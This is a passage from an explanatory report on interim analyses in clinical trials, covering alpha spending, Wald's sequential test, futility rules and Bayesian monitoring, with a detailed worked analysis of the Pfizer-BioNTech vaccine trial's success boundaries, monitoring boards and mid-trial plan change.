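where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 2.24 is the value that makes α(1) equal 2.5%. The Pocock-like function is α(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t).

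The first threshold is the value that a useless vaccine would exceed with probability α(t₁). The statistician then sets the second threshold so that a useless vaccine would cross a threshold for the first time at the second look with probability α(t₂) − α(t₁), and sets later thresholds the same way. Each calculation uses only past and present looks, so the statistician doesn't need to know when the next one will be.

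Suppose a 150-case trial plans one interim look at 75 cases, but 80 have accumulated by the time the committee meets. The information fraction is then 0.53 instead of 0.50, so the false-positive rate allowed at that look rises from 0.15% to 0.21% and the threshold falls from 2.96 to 2.87. This adjustment controls the overall error rate only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results. A committee that sees a nearly significant result and schedules another look a week later can push the error rate above its limit.

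In a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal for stroke, the choice of spending function determined whether the trial stopped early. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and used a spending approach that set a one-sided threshold of p < 0.0125 at the first look, when 25% of them had completed follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, so the trial stopped. An O'Brien-Fleming-like function with a total of 2.5% would have required a p-value below about 0.00001, and the trial would have continued. In this case the estimated effect changed little with more data. The odds ratio was 2.24 at the interim look and 2.28 when the investigators included all 221 patients enrolled by then.

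### The sequential probability ratio test and continuous monitoring

Group sequential designs check the data a few times, while continuous monitoring checks after every patient or case. If continuous monitoring can go on indefinitely, no fixed z-threshold can control the false-positive rate. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for inspecting military supplies during the Second World War, controls the rate by tracking the likelihood ratio instead of the z-score.

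The test compares two specific hypotheses, for example that efficacy is 30% and that it is 60%. After each case, the statistician updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data at 60% efficacy divided by their probability at 30%. A case has a 41.2% chance of coming from the vaccine group if efficacy is 30%, and a 28.6% chance if it is 60%. A vaccine-group case therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.286 ÷ 0.412, or 0.69, and a placebo-group case multiplies it by 0.714 ÷ 0.588, or 1.21.

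The trial stops for success when the ratio reaches power ÷ type I error rate, and for failure when it falls to (1 − power) ÷ (1 − type I error rate). With 90% power and a 2.5% type I error rate, these limits are 36 and about 0.10. The trial would stop for success if the first 19 cases were all in the placebo group, and for failure if the first seven were all in the vaccine group.

A trial can check the ratio after every case and still limit false positives, because if efficacy is really 30%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The next case multiplies the ratio by 0.69 with probability 0.412 and by 1.21 with probability 0.588, so the average multiplier is 1, apart from rounding. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever holding £40, because a higher chance would make the game worth more than the £1 stake. A threshold of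 40 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 2.5% for any number of looks. By this argument, Wald's threshold of 36 guarantees only 2.8%, but the actual rate is close to 2.5% because some trials stop for failure before they can reach 36.

The test needs about 87 cases on average if efficacy is 60% and about 59 if it is 30%, compared with 150 for a single analysis with the same error rates. No other test with those error rates needs fewer cases on average under either hypothesis. However, the number of cases has no upper limit. If efficacy is about 47%, between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 115 cases and an individual trial can run well past 150.

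Vaccine developers have other reasons to prefer a few planned looks. Testing after every case would require a committee to see unblinded data each time, and a trial that stopped after 19 cases would provide little evidence about severe disease, side effects or how long protection lasts. The fair-game argument also supports tests that average the likelihood ratio over many possible effect sizes, so planners don't have to pick one. These "always-valid" tests are candidates for AI evaluations, which can produce thousands of results.

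### Futility stopping and non-binding boundaries

Stopping a trial for futility does not raise the type I error rate, because it only removes chances to cross the success boundary.

Stopping a trial early for low estimated efficacy reduces power, because an effective vaccine can perform poorly at first by chance. For example, a 150-case trial might stop at 75 cases if estimated efficacy is below 30%, and otherwise test once at the end. It would abandon half of vaccines whose true efficacy is exactly 30%, but only about 1% of those with 60% efficacy. For a vaccine with 60% efficacy, the rule therefore lowers power by less than one percentage point. It also lowers the false-positive rate from 2.5% to about 2.47%.

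Planners could use that small amount of unused error to lower the success boundary slightly, which would make the futility boundary binding. If the committee then continued a trial that had crossed the futility boundary, the error rate would exceed 2.5%, because the planners had counted on the trial stopping. With a non-binding boundary, planners calculate the success thresholds as if there were no futility rule, so the committee can overrule it and the error rate still stays within 2.5%. In the example, this leaves 0.03 percentage points of the allowed error unused, though stricter futility rules leave more.

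SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after stroke, used non-binding futility rules. The investigators planned to enrol 1,400 patients and to check for both efficacy and futility after about 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 had completed follow-up. They would consider stopping for futility if the two-sided p-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, a threshold that fell to 0.293 by the fourth. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. A favourable outcome had occurred in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

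Other futility rules estimate the probability that the trial will succeed if it continues. Conditional power is this probability under a stated assumption about the remaining patients, such as the effect the planners originally expected or the effect seen so far. Predictive power is the average of this probability over the plausible effects. According to Ciolino and colleagues, a value below 10% to 20% usually counts as futile. They recommend that committees treat interim results as guidance and don't consider them in isolation. They also warn that stopping for futility makes the estimated effect less precise, biases it towards no effect, and may hide differences in secondary outcomes.

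### Do Bayesian trials need a correction?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each effect size seemed before the trial. Updating it with the data gives a posterior probability, such as a 96% chance that the drug has some benefit. This probability does not depend on how many times the investigators looked at the data. If they stop because of data already in the calculation, the decision to stop adds no information about the drug. Zhou and Ji note an exception for trials that stop because of outside information, such as another trial's positive result.

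Nobody disputes the 39% false-positive rate in their example. The disagreement is over whether it matters, and they distinguish three positions.

On the frequentist-oriented view, a Bayesian trial must meet the same type I error limit as any other. To meet it, planners can raise the posterior thresholds or choose a more sceptical prior. For example, if patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.054 brings the overall type I error rate back to 5% for a trial with five looks and a threshold of 0.95. The best argument for this approach is that the limit on false positives holds even for people who disagree about the prior, so a regulator does not have to trust the developer's view of how promising the drug was.

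Critics reply that the correction makes the prior meaningless. A standard deviation of 0.054 amounts to near certainty that the drug's benefit is smaller than about a tenth of the normal variation between patients, and the planners adopt that belief only because they intend to look five times. The same data from 1,000 patients could then pass in a trial with one look and fail in a trial with five. The type I error rate is also calculated as if the drug were useless, and nobody knows whether it is. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, argues that regulators should care about the probability, given the data, that a drug they approve is useless.

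Subjective Bayesians accept this and leave the number of looks out of the calculation. They think the prior should reflect what the investigator believes, and the threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If approving a useless drug is 19 times as bad as missing a good one, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95, at every look.

Donald Berry, a Bayesian statistician, answered the objection that an investigator could keep recruiting until the posterior probability reached 95%. He pointed out that its expected value after the next patient always equals its current value, and that a probability of 94% may never reach 95%. A trial that starts at 50% has at most a 53% chance of reaching 95% (0.50 ÷ 0.95), averaged over all the effects the prior allows.

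Zhou and Ji prove that if the prior matches the real distribution of drug effects, at most 5% of the drugs that pass a 0.95 threshold are useless, regardless of the number of looks. In their example, at most 5.3% of the useless drugs pass. The 39% figure applies to a drug whose effect is exactly zero, whereas under their wide prior most useless drugs do substantial harm and rarely pass, even with repeated looks.

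So the subjective position depends on a good prior. Suppose 90% of drugs have no effect and the other 10% work so well that they always pass. With one look, 5% of the ineffective drugs pass, and they make up 31% of all successes. With five looks, 13% of the ineffective drugs pass, and they make up 54% of all successes, even though every successful trial reported a posterior probability above 95%. Better priors would prevent this, but a developer with a favourite candidate has little reason to choose them.

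Under the calibrated position, planners try to test the prior. They simulate many trials in which the true effects vary as they plausibly do in practice, then set the thresholds so that few of the declared successes are false. Supporters argue that this describes drug development better than imagining one trial repeated many times with a drug that has exactly zero effect. The approach is also less strict, because it does not require control of the false-positive rate in the worst case.

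Someone still has to decide which effects are plausible. If planners used past results from similar drugs, drug classes with many successes would face an easier test, which might draw research towards fashionable areas. If they used every past trial, they would have to combine outcomes as different as survival and blood pressure.

Zhou and Ji suggest the calibrated approach for drug screening and early trials, the subjective approach for rare diseases and small paediatric trials, and the frequentist-oriented approach for large confirmatory trials. They regard the subjective view as ideal in principle but still recommend using error rates to explain a design to others. For a vaccine intended for millions of people, the case for limiting the type I error rate is strong, because developers, regulators and the public start with different beliefs and a mistake would have serious consequences.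 Pfizer and BioNTech set such a limit in their trial, with Bayesian thresholds that kept the overall type I error rate at 2.5%.

### What regulators ask for now

In January 2026 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which mainly covers trials whose primary analysis is Bayesian. The draft is non-binding and marked "not for implementation". According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the agency had long accepted Bayesian methods for certain products, but these methods had played a limited role in the pivotal trials that support approval.

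The draft keeps the type I error rate as one way to set the success threshold, but a developer and the FDA can agree on another. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses disappointment that calibration to the type I error rate is listed first, but welcomes the alternatives, which include criteria based on weighing benefits against risks. FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* explains that the usual error-rate criterion may not suit a trial that borrows information from earlier ones. The success criterion in such trials is most often a posterior probability that the effect exceeds some threshold.

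Developers who choose a Bayesian design have more to justify in advance. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that regulators expect explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors, an assessment of how the design would perform (often by simulation) and computations they can check. These requirements address the weakness of the subjective position because they let regulators examine the prior before the data arrive.

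The FDA has also shown some flexibility about the 2.5% level itself. In a revised draft guidance on what counts as substantial evidence of effectiveness, it discusses p-values above the one-sided 0.025 threshold as part of a more flexible approach to statistical analysis, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft accompanied a US government initiative of June 2026. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a concept paper on Bayesian methods that will shape its future guidelines, as Slawther (2026) reported in *EMA Seeks To Improve Regulatory Clarity On Bayesian Methods In Clinical Trials*.

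Regulators are also working on a common international guideline, known as E20, for trials that change according to interim results. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on shared standards, endorsed a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on 25 June 2025 and opened it for consultation. Respondents asked for explicit recognition of platform trials and more worked examples (EMA, *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*). After the ICH assembly met in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not list E20 among the guidelines that had advanced. The next assembly is scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026 in Prague (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*).

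## How did the Pfizer-BioNTech success rule work?

Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian model to calculate the posterior probability that their vaccine's efficacy exceeded 30%. They would declare the vaccine effective if that probability was above 99.5% at an interim analysis or above 98.6% at the final one. Before the efficacy data arrived, the companies worked out the largest number of COVID-19 cases the vaccine group could have at each analysis for the vaccine to meet this rule, so in practice they could apply it by counting cases.

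### From efficacy to the vaccine group's share of cases

The rule uses p, the vaccine group's share of cases, which the protocol calls θ. If c people in the placebo group fall ill, a vaccine group of the same size followed for the same time should have about c × (1 − VE) cases. The total is then c × (2 − VE), which gives the formula in the first section:

θ = (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

The number c cancels out, so θ depends on the vaccine and not on the size of the epidemic. Turning the formula around gives

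VE = 1 − θ ÷ (1 − θ)

At 30% efficacy, θ is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 0.4118. A smaller θ means higher efficacy, so efficacy is above 30% exactly when θ is below 0.4118.

Real groups never have exactly equal follow-up. *Improving Bayesian estimation*, a 2021 paper on estimating vaccine efficacy, gives the general formula, with s_v and s_c for the total follow-up time in the vaccine and placebo groups (*Improving Bayesian estimation* (2021)):

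θ = s_v(1 − VE) ÷ [s_v(1 − VE) + s_c]

In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the difference in follow-up between the groups hardly mattered. The personal statistics notebook *covid 19 vaccine efficacy* gives 2,214 person-years for the vaccine group and 2,222 for the placebo group. Using those figures instead of assuming equal follow-up changes the vaccine group's share of cases at 30% efficacy from 0.4118 to 0.4109.

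### The prior, and how cases update it

For the prior distribution of θ, Pfizer chose a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here 0.700102 and 1. The parameters behave like cases counted before the trial began, about 0.7 of a case in the vaccine group and one in the placebo group. The average of the distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

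0.700102 ÷ 1.700102 = 0.4118

This matches 30% efficacy. The odd digits seem to come from rounding. The exact share at 30% efficacy is 0.41176…, which gives a first parameter of 0.7. Rounding the share to 0.4118 before solving for the parameter gives 0.4118 ÷ 0.5882 = 0.700102.

Pfizer described the prior as "minimally informative" and said its centre could be considered pessimistic. The first description is accurate, because the prior has the weight of 1.7 cases in a trial that planned for 164, and its 95% interval for efficacy runs from −2,620% to 99.5%. The statistician Senn (2021) puts its variance at about 1/11, slightly more than the 1/12 of a prior that treats every value of θ as equally likely.

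The prior is only partly "pessimistic". Its average for the vaccine group's share of COVID-19 cases corresponds to 30% efficacy, but the distribution is lopsided, and its median corresponds to about 41%. Before any data, the prior gives a 54% chance that efficacy exceeds 30%, a 19% chance that it exceeds 90%, and a 38% chance that the vaccine makes COVID-19 more likely.

Updating the prior takes one step. If X of the N cases are in the vaccine group, the probability of that split is proportional to θ^X × (1 − θ)^(N − X). The prior is proportional to θ^(0.700102 − 1) × (1 − θ)^(1 − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and since the exponents simply add, the result is another beta distribution:

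θ, given the data, follows Beta(0.700102 + X, 1 + N − X)

In this beta-binomial model, each case in the vaccine group adds 1 to the first parameter, and each case in the placebo group adds 1 to the second. The posterior probability that efficacy exceeds 30% is the area under the updated curve to the left of 0.4118.

### The first boundary worked by hand

At the first planned look, after 32 cases, the vaccine could pass with 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy is then 1 − 6/26, or 76.9%. The vaccine passes if more than 99.5% of the posterior distribution, which has parameters 6.7 and 27, lies below 0.4118.

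Areas under a beta curve are awkward to compute by hand unless both parameters are whole numbers, in which case they equal binomial probabilities. Rounding 6.7 up to 7 helps, and it slightly disadvantages the vaccine, so a pass with 7 guarantees a pass with 6.7. The area to the left of 0.4118 for parameters 7 and 27 equals the chance of at least 7 vaccine-group cases among 33, if each case has a 41.18% chance of being in that group. It is easier to add up the chances of 6 or fewer:

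| Vaccine-group cases out of 33 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.324% |
| 5 | 0.099% |
| 4 | 0.024% |
| 3 | 0.005% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.001% |
| Total | 0.453% |

The probability that efficacy exceeds 30% is therefore at least 99.55%, which is enough. With the unrounded 6.7 it is 99.65%.

With one more case in the vaccine group, the result would have missed the success threshold. A split of 7 to 25 gives parameters of 7.7 and 26. Rounding 7.7 down to 7 now favours the vaccine, so the same method gives a probability of at most 99.36%. The unrounded figure is 98.9%.

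### The boundaries at all five analyses

Pfizer planned four interim analyses and a final one. The table gives the splits as vaccine-group cases to placebo-group cases.

| Total cases | Required probability that VE exceeds 30% | Success if the split is at least as good as | Estimated VE at that split | Futility if the split is at least as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.5% | 6 : 26 | 76.9% | 15 : 17 |
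| 62 | 99.5% | 15 : 47 | 68.1% | 26 : 36 |
| 92 | 99.5% | 25 : 67 | 62.7% | 35 : 57 |
| 120 | 99.5% | 35 : 85 | 58.8% | None |
| 164 | 98.6% | 53 : 111 | 52.3% | None |

The companies dropped the 32-case look before carrying it out, for operational reasons, according to Pfizer's *Final Analysis Interim Report* (2020).

The efficacy estimate required to pass falls as cases accumulate, because more data makes a given estimate more certain. Even at the final analysis, the required estimate is above 50%, so a vaccine that passed would also meet the FDA's minimum estimate of 50%.

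The rule made it easier to declare success early than the classical boundaries did. Its limit of six cases out of 32 is close to the five out of 30 that Pocock's boundary allowed in the 150-case example, while O'Brien and Fleming's boundary allowed none. Like Pocock's boundary, the rule kept the same threshold, in this case 99.5%, at every interim analysis. A vaccine with 95% efficacy would have crossed the boundary at 32 cases more than 99.9% of the time.

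### How often would the rule declare success?

Pfizer calculated how often a trial under this rule would succeed for several values of the true efficacy. Each row of the table gives the chance that the trial would first succeed at that row's analysis.

| Total cases | True VE 30% | True VE 50% | True VE 60% | True VE 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.6% | 5.4% | 15.0% | 72.2% |
| 62 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
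| 92 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| 164 | 0.7% | 19.6% | 22.0% | under 0.1% |
| Overall | 2.1% | 43.9% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

(The first column adds up to 2.0% because of rounding.)

A vaccine with 30% efficacy would have a 2.1% chance of passing overall, which is the type I error rate. Success means claiming that efficacy exceeds 30%, so any success by a vaccine with exactly 30% efficacy is a false positive. Less effective vaccines would pass less often, so 2.1% is the highest false positive rate for any vaccine the rule was meant to reject. At the 32-case look, for example, a vaccine with no effect would have about a 0.03% chance of passing, compared with 0.6% for one with 30% efficacy.

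Meeting the 99.5% threshold at the first interim analysis leaves a 0.5% chance that efficacy is 30% or less, close to the 0.6% false-positive rate at that analysis. The threshold alone does not determine the overall false-positive rate, because repeated analyses raise it. Pfizer therefore set the thresholds to keep the rate for the whole plan within 2.5%.

A vaccine of moderate efficacy was much less likely to pass. One with a true efficacy of 50%, the minimum the FDA required for the estimated efficacy, would have failed 56% of the time. The planners aimed for good power at a true efficacy of 60% and were prepared to miss some vaccines just above the level they regarded as worthwhile.

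At 60% efficacy, the power in the table is 86.6%, below the 90% that the planners expected from 164 cases. Part of the gap comes from the futility rule, because the table counts a trial that stops for futility as a failure. If the committee ignored this rule, the power would be about 88%, by a rough calculation.

### The futility rule

The trial could stop for futility if its predictive power, the predicted probability of eventual success, fell below 5%.

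The first futility boundary was 15 vaccine-group cases out of 32, which gives a posterior distribution for θ with parameters 15.7 and 18. For the trial to succeed at 164 cases, no more than 38 of the remaining 132 could be in the vaccine group. To estimate the probability of that, a statistician draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates the next 132 cases with it, and repeats this many times, counting how often the vaccine group has 38 or fewer. A normal approximation gives a probability of roughly 3%, so the trial could stop. With 14 vaccine-group cases, it is roughly 7%, and the trial would continue.

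At the third look, the rule would stop a trial whose estimated efficacy was 38.6%, even though this is above 30%. With 35 of the first 92 cases in the vaccine group, the trial could succeed only if that group had at most 18 of the remaining 72, which would require considerably better results than the vaccine had produced so far.

Pfizer calculated that about 79% of trials of a vaccine with 30% efficacy would stop for futility at one of the first three looks, and that the rule would mistakenly stop about 5% of trials of a vaccine with 60% efficacy. Pfizer made the boundary non-binding. The same rough method suggests that ignoring it would raise the type I error rate from 2.1% to about 2.2%, still within the limit.

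### The result

The trial had two primary efficacy endpoints. The first was COVID-19 at least seven days after the second dose in people with no sign of earlier infection, and the second was the same illness in all participants, including those infected before. The companies would test the second only if the first succeeded. This order limited the overall chance of a false claim without dividing the allowed error between the endpoints. If the vaccine's true efficacy was 30% or less on the first endpoint, the trial could make a false claim only after wrongly passing that endpoint, which would happen at most 2.5% of the time. If efficacy was 30% or less only on the second endpoint, the chance of wrongly passing that one was also at most 2.5%.

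For the first endpoint, 8 of the final 170 cases were in the vaccine group and 162 were in the placebo group, which gave an estimated efficacy of 95.0% (95% interval, 90.3% to 97.6%). For the second endpoint, the vaccine group had 9 cases and the placebo group had 169, which gave an estimated efficacy of 94.6% (95% interval, 89.9% to 97.3%).

These results were far from the boundary. If the vaccine had 30% efficacy, about 70 of the 170 cases would be expected in the vaccine group, and the limit for success was about 55. The trial would have failed only if more than 45 of the placebo group's cases had occurred in the vaccine group instead. Under the beta-binomial model, the posterior parameters are 8.7 and 163, and the probability that efficacy is 30% or less is below one in a trillion trillion. This probability depends on the model being right and doesn't account for problems such as missed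 diagnoses, but no plausible rate of such errors would have reversed the conclusion.

### Were the results reported in a Bayesian way?

Ji and Yuan (2021) made the best-known criticism of the analysis in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis for the BNT162b2*. They accepted that the vaccine worked but argued that the article reporting the trial had mixed two kinds of statistics. The article correctly labelled the range from 90.3% to 97.6% as a credible interval in its table but called it a confidence interval in the text. Given the data and the prior, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true efficacy, a conclusion that a confidence interval does not support.

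They also objected that the article mentioned the posterior probabilities, on which the success rule depended, only in its discussion section. They calculated a probability above 99.99% that efficacy exceeded 30%, and a 98% probability that it exceeded 90%. The second probability is far more useful to someone deciding whether to use the vaccine, and a confidence interval cannot give it.

This criticism of the reporting is fair, but it barely affects the numbers, because the prior was so weak that the credible interval nearly coincides with the 90% to 98% that Benkeser calculated. With a strong prior, such as one that borrowed data from earlier trials, the two kinds of interval could differ a good deal, and the wrong label would mislead readers. Ji and Yuan propose abbreviating credible intervals as "BI", since both kinds now share "CI".

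They also complained that the protocol and the article did not report the details of the model. The protocol did name the beta-binomial model and give the exact prior, which was enough for Ji and Yuan to reproduce the published intervals. It left other details, such as how to calculate the boundaries, to a separate statistical analysis plan.

### Would a different model have changed the answer?

A second group of criticisms concerns the beta-binomial model. It treats the total number of cases as fixed and describes only how they divide between the groups, but the trial recruited people and waited to see who fell ill. Ji and Yuan therefore preferred a model with a separate infection probability and an independent prior for each group. *Improving Bayesian estimation* similarly points out that the beta-binomial method replaces the full likelihood (the probability of all the data) with the part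 that describes the split. Gasparini (2026), in *New Shorter Small‐Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, calls the method a "hybrid approach" because it combines a binomial distribution from frequentist statistics with a Bayesian prior.

In principle, the discarded total number of cases contains information. If researchers knew that exactly 1% of unvaccinated people would fall ill, an unusually low total would be evidence that the vaccine worked. But the rate in 2020 was highly uncertain, so a low total could equally mean that the epidemic had receded. Researchers use the placebo group to tell these explanations apart, and the split between the groups already includes the placebo cases.

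The journal version of the critique, Ji and Yuan (2025), reports results for the first endpoint under both models and several priors, which allows a direct check.

| Model and prior | Average efficacy in the posterior | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial, protocol's prior | 94.6% | 90.3% to 97.6% |
| Beta-binomial, a tenth of that prior's weight | 95.0% | 90.8% to 97.9% |
| Beta-binomial, prior with no weight | 95.0% | 90.9% to 97.9% |
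| Separate rates, priors with no weight | 95.0% | 90.9% to 97.9% |
| Separate rates, weak priors centred on 30% efficacy | 94.8% | 90.6% to 97.7% |

With priors that carry no weight, the two models give the same answer to one decimal place, so ignoring the total made almost no difference here. The prior made slightly more difference. It adds 0.7 of a case to a vaccine group with only 8, which lowers the average from 95.0% to 94.6%. The headline figure of 95.0% differs from the average in the first row because it is calculated directly from the observed rates, without a prior.

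The paper mistakenly describes the priors with no weight as constant. A constant prior adds one case to each group, but the paper's formulas add none. A constant prior would give an efficacy estimate of about 94.4%. The choice of prior again changes the estimate by about half a percentage point, which is small given that the trial only needed to show efficacy above 30%.

### The 2.90% error rate

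*adabay* (He and Yu, 2026), a software paper from August 2026, reports a type I error rate that appears to contradict Pfizer's 2.1%. The paper introduces a program for designing Bayesian trials and uses the Pfizer-BioNTech trial as one of its examples. In a million simulated trials for each scenario, the example had a type I error rate of 2.90%, above the usual limit of 2.5%, and a power of 87.68%.

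He and Yu had redesigned the trial to suit their software, though, and the redesign differs from the protocol in several ways:

- The simulated trial looks at the data after fixed amounts of follow-up, from 1,270 to 6,510 person-years per group, instead of after fixed numbers of cases. At 60% efficacy the last look would come at about 164 cases, as planned, but at 30% it would come at about 199.
- It models each group's case count separately, with a prior on each infection rate, instead of modelling the split.
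- It requires a probability above 99% at every look. That is easier to reach than the protocol's 99.5% at the four interim looks and harder than its 98.6% at the end.
- It stops for futility when the probability that efficacy is below 30% exceeds 90%, and the simulation treats that rule as binding.

He and Yu call the example uncalibrated, meaning they used conventional thresholds without adjusting them to meet an error limit. Their 2.90% is good evidence that a 99% threshold, applied at five analyses, can pass more than 2.5% of vaccines with 30% efficacy, but it is not evidence that the protocol's rule did so.

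The example also wrongly places the vaccine's crossing of the success boundary at the fourth interim analysis. Pfizer lists only a first interim analysis for efficacy, with data up to 4 November 2020, and a final analysis with data up to 14 November.

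## Who could see the results, and what happened when a plan changed mid-trial?

Pfizer's success rule limited false positives only if nobody could use the accumulating results to decide when to apply it. Vaccine trials guarded against this by restricting who could see how many cases were in each group. In October 2020, mid-trial, Pfizer and BioNTech dropped the interim analysis planned at 32 cases and left swabs untested until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the change. This did not weaken the statistical evidence, but it led to accusations about the timing that were still in dispute in 2025.

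### Who sees what

A company that could see how cases split between the vaccine and placebo groups could help its vaccine in many ways without altering any data. It could hold an interim analysis early after a good week, or recruit more heavily where the vaccine seemed to do well. A protocol can't forbid every such choice, so trials hide the results from the people who make those choices.

A small team of statisticians, separate from the staff who run the trial, knows which group each participant is in and prepares tables of results by group. The data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts, compares these results with the boundaries and usually tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue.

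Even the message "continue" reveals something about the results. Under Pfizer's original plan, "continue" at 62 cases would have meant that between 16 and 25 of them were in the vaccine group, unless the committee had overruled a boundary. Anyone with the published protocol could have worked out that the estimated efficacy was between 32% and 65%. Planners accept this because the range is wide and because stopping rules are of little use if nobody acts on them.

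The committee advises the sponsor, which makes the decision because it is legally responsible for the trial and answers to regulators. Crossing a boundary is not enough to make that decision, because a vaccine could pass on efficacy while the committee was worried about a side effect.

### One board for several trials

In June 2020, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) set up a single board to monitor the vaccine trials funded by Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. In spring 2021, the board was monitoring the Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax trials. Pfizer's trial did not receive this funding and had its own committee.

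The NIAID board had 11 members from the United States, Brazil, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with expertise ranging from vaccinology to bioethics. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, a 2021 paper by board members and staff (Joffe, Babiker and colleagues), describes its work. Members could receive $200 per meeting and could have no financial relationship with a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Some had only recently ended such ties. One had advised Merck, Sanofi Pasteur and Pfizer on vaccines before June 2020, and another had received research funding from Pfizer until May 2020.

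The board met by video more than 25 times in its first year or so, usually to discuss one trial. Each meeting had several parts:

- The members first met alone, with only the board's secretary, a NIAID statistician, to discuss reports they had read beforehand.
- Company and government representatives then joined them and presented combined data on recruitment, data quality and safety, without a breakdown by group.
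- After those representatives left, the statisticians who knew the assignments presented safety and efficacy by group. The company paid these statisticians under a contract, but they were otherwise independent of it.
- The members agreed on their recommendations in private and then gave them to the trial's oversight group.

This oversight group had three members, one from NIAID, one from the government agency that paid for much of the vaccine work, and one from the company. The company helped decide what to do with the board's advice but saw the data only if the board released them. After the first interim analysis of Moderna's trial, the board recommended unblinding the company and the government agencies because the vaccine group had far fewer cases. Moderna could then use the results to apply for authorisation.

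The board did much of its statistical work before there were any results. Anastasios Tsiatis, one of its statisticians, said in NC State's *Behind the Scenes of COVID-19 Vaccine Review* that he and his colleagues checked the sample-size calculations and analysis plans when a company first proposed a trial. Some companies had proposed continuous monitoring for efficacy, starting from a small number of cases, while others planned one or two looks at the data. Joffe and colleagues considered all the plans statistically valid, but the board recommended one or two looks for every trial, partly because the public would find a uniform standard easier to understand and trust.

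Safety took up more of the board's time than efficacy. When a participant had a serious illness that the vaccine might have caused, the board learned which group that person was in, because it could not judge the cause otherwise. In Janssen's trial, a vaccine recipient developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain, and a low platelet count. The trial paused, and the board later endorsed resuming it. No other participant had the same illness, and a single case among tens of thousands of people can easily be a coincidence. But more cases appeared after the vaccine was authorised, and US authorities recommended a pause in its use, which lasted ten days.

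Monitoring several trials gave the board an advantage over separate committees. When reports from Europe linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to blood clots, the board could check all its trials for similar events. Joffe and colleagues, who served on the board, say nobody interfered with its work, but its charter did put some limits on its independence. For example, the chair needed the company's permission to discuss safety issues with the FDA.

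### The dispute with AstraZeneca

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in its US trial, based on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board, which knew of later cases, told the company and NIAID that the announcement relied on outdated information. NIAID made this concern public early the next day. According to press reports, the board's letter put efficacy between 69% and 74% based on more recent data. On 25 March AstraZeneca revised its figure to 76%, based on 190 cases.

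The difference between 79% and 76% could easily have been due to chance, since the 95% interval for the later estimate ran from 68% to 82%. The vaccine would have met the FDA's criterion at any of these figures. AstraZeneca also said it had fixed the February cut-off in advance, so it had not searched for a favourable date.

The board objected to the use of the interim result after the interim analysis was over. A planned cut-off determines which data a company uses to test for success, but the estimate from those data is no longer the best one once the company has newer data. Readers of a press release will assume they are seeing the best estimate. A company that could choose between the two estimates would tend to publish the higher one.

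The dispute also showed that an advisory board has few powers. Members had promised in writing to keep the board's discussions confidential, and they had no authority to correct a company's announcement. The correction reached the public because a government institute was willing to publish it. A committee that answered only to the company would have had more difficulty getting it published.

### How Pfizer and BioNTech changed their plan

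Pfizer and BioNTech had originally planned their first look at 32 cases. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, told Science that they chose this number based on a cautious assumption about how fast the virus would spread. He thought it would be wrong to wait months for another 30 cases if the first 32 already showed that the vaccine was very effective. On 29 September 2020, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still predicting that results might arrive by late October.

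The FDA wanted more cases to support a request for emergency authorisation. For a vaccine that only just passed at 32 cases, the exact 95% interval for efficacy would have been about 43% to 92%. An analysis that early would also have provided almost no information about severe disease, because few of the cases were severe.

In mid-October the trial still had fewer than 32 confirmed cases, but the epidemic in the United States was growing fast. New cases among participants rose from one or two a day to ten or more. At that rate the trial would reach 62 cases soon after 32, so the companies had little reason to resist the FDA's request. Kathrin Jansen, the head of vaccine research at Pfizer, said the agency had "strongly recommended" the change. Sahin said "This was our decision" and denied that the election had influenced it. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA could recommend a change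 and leave the decision to the companies.

William Gruber, who led Pfizer's clinical research on vaccines, dated the decision to late October, according to a press report quoted in Future of Capitalism's *Pfizer Vaccine Timeline* (2020). The companies then stopped having their laboratory confirm cases and left the nasal swabs in storage. According to the same report, the FDA knew about this.

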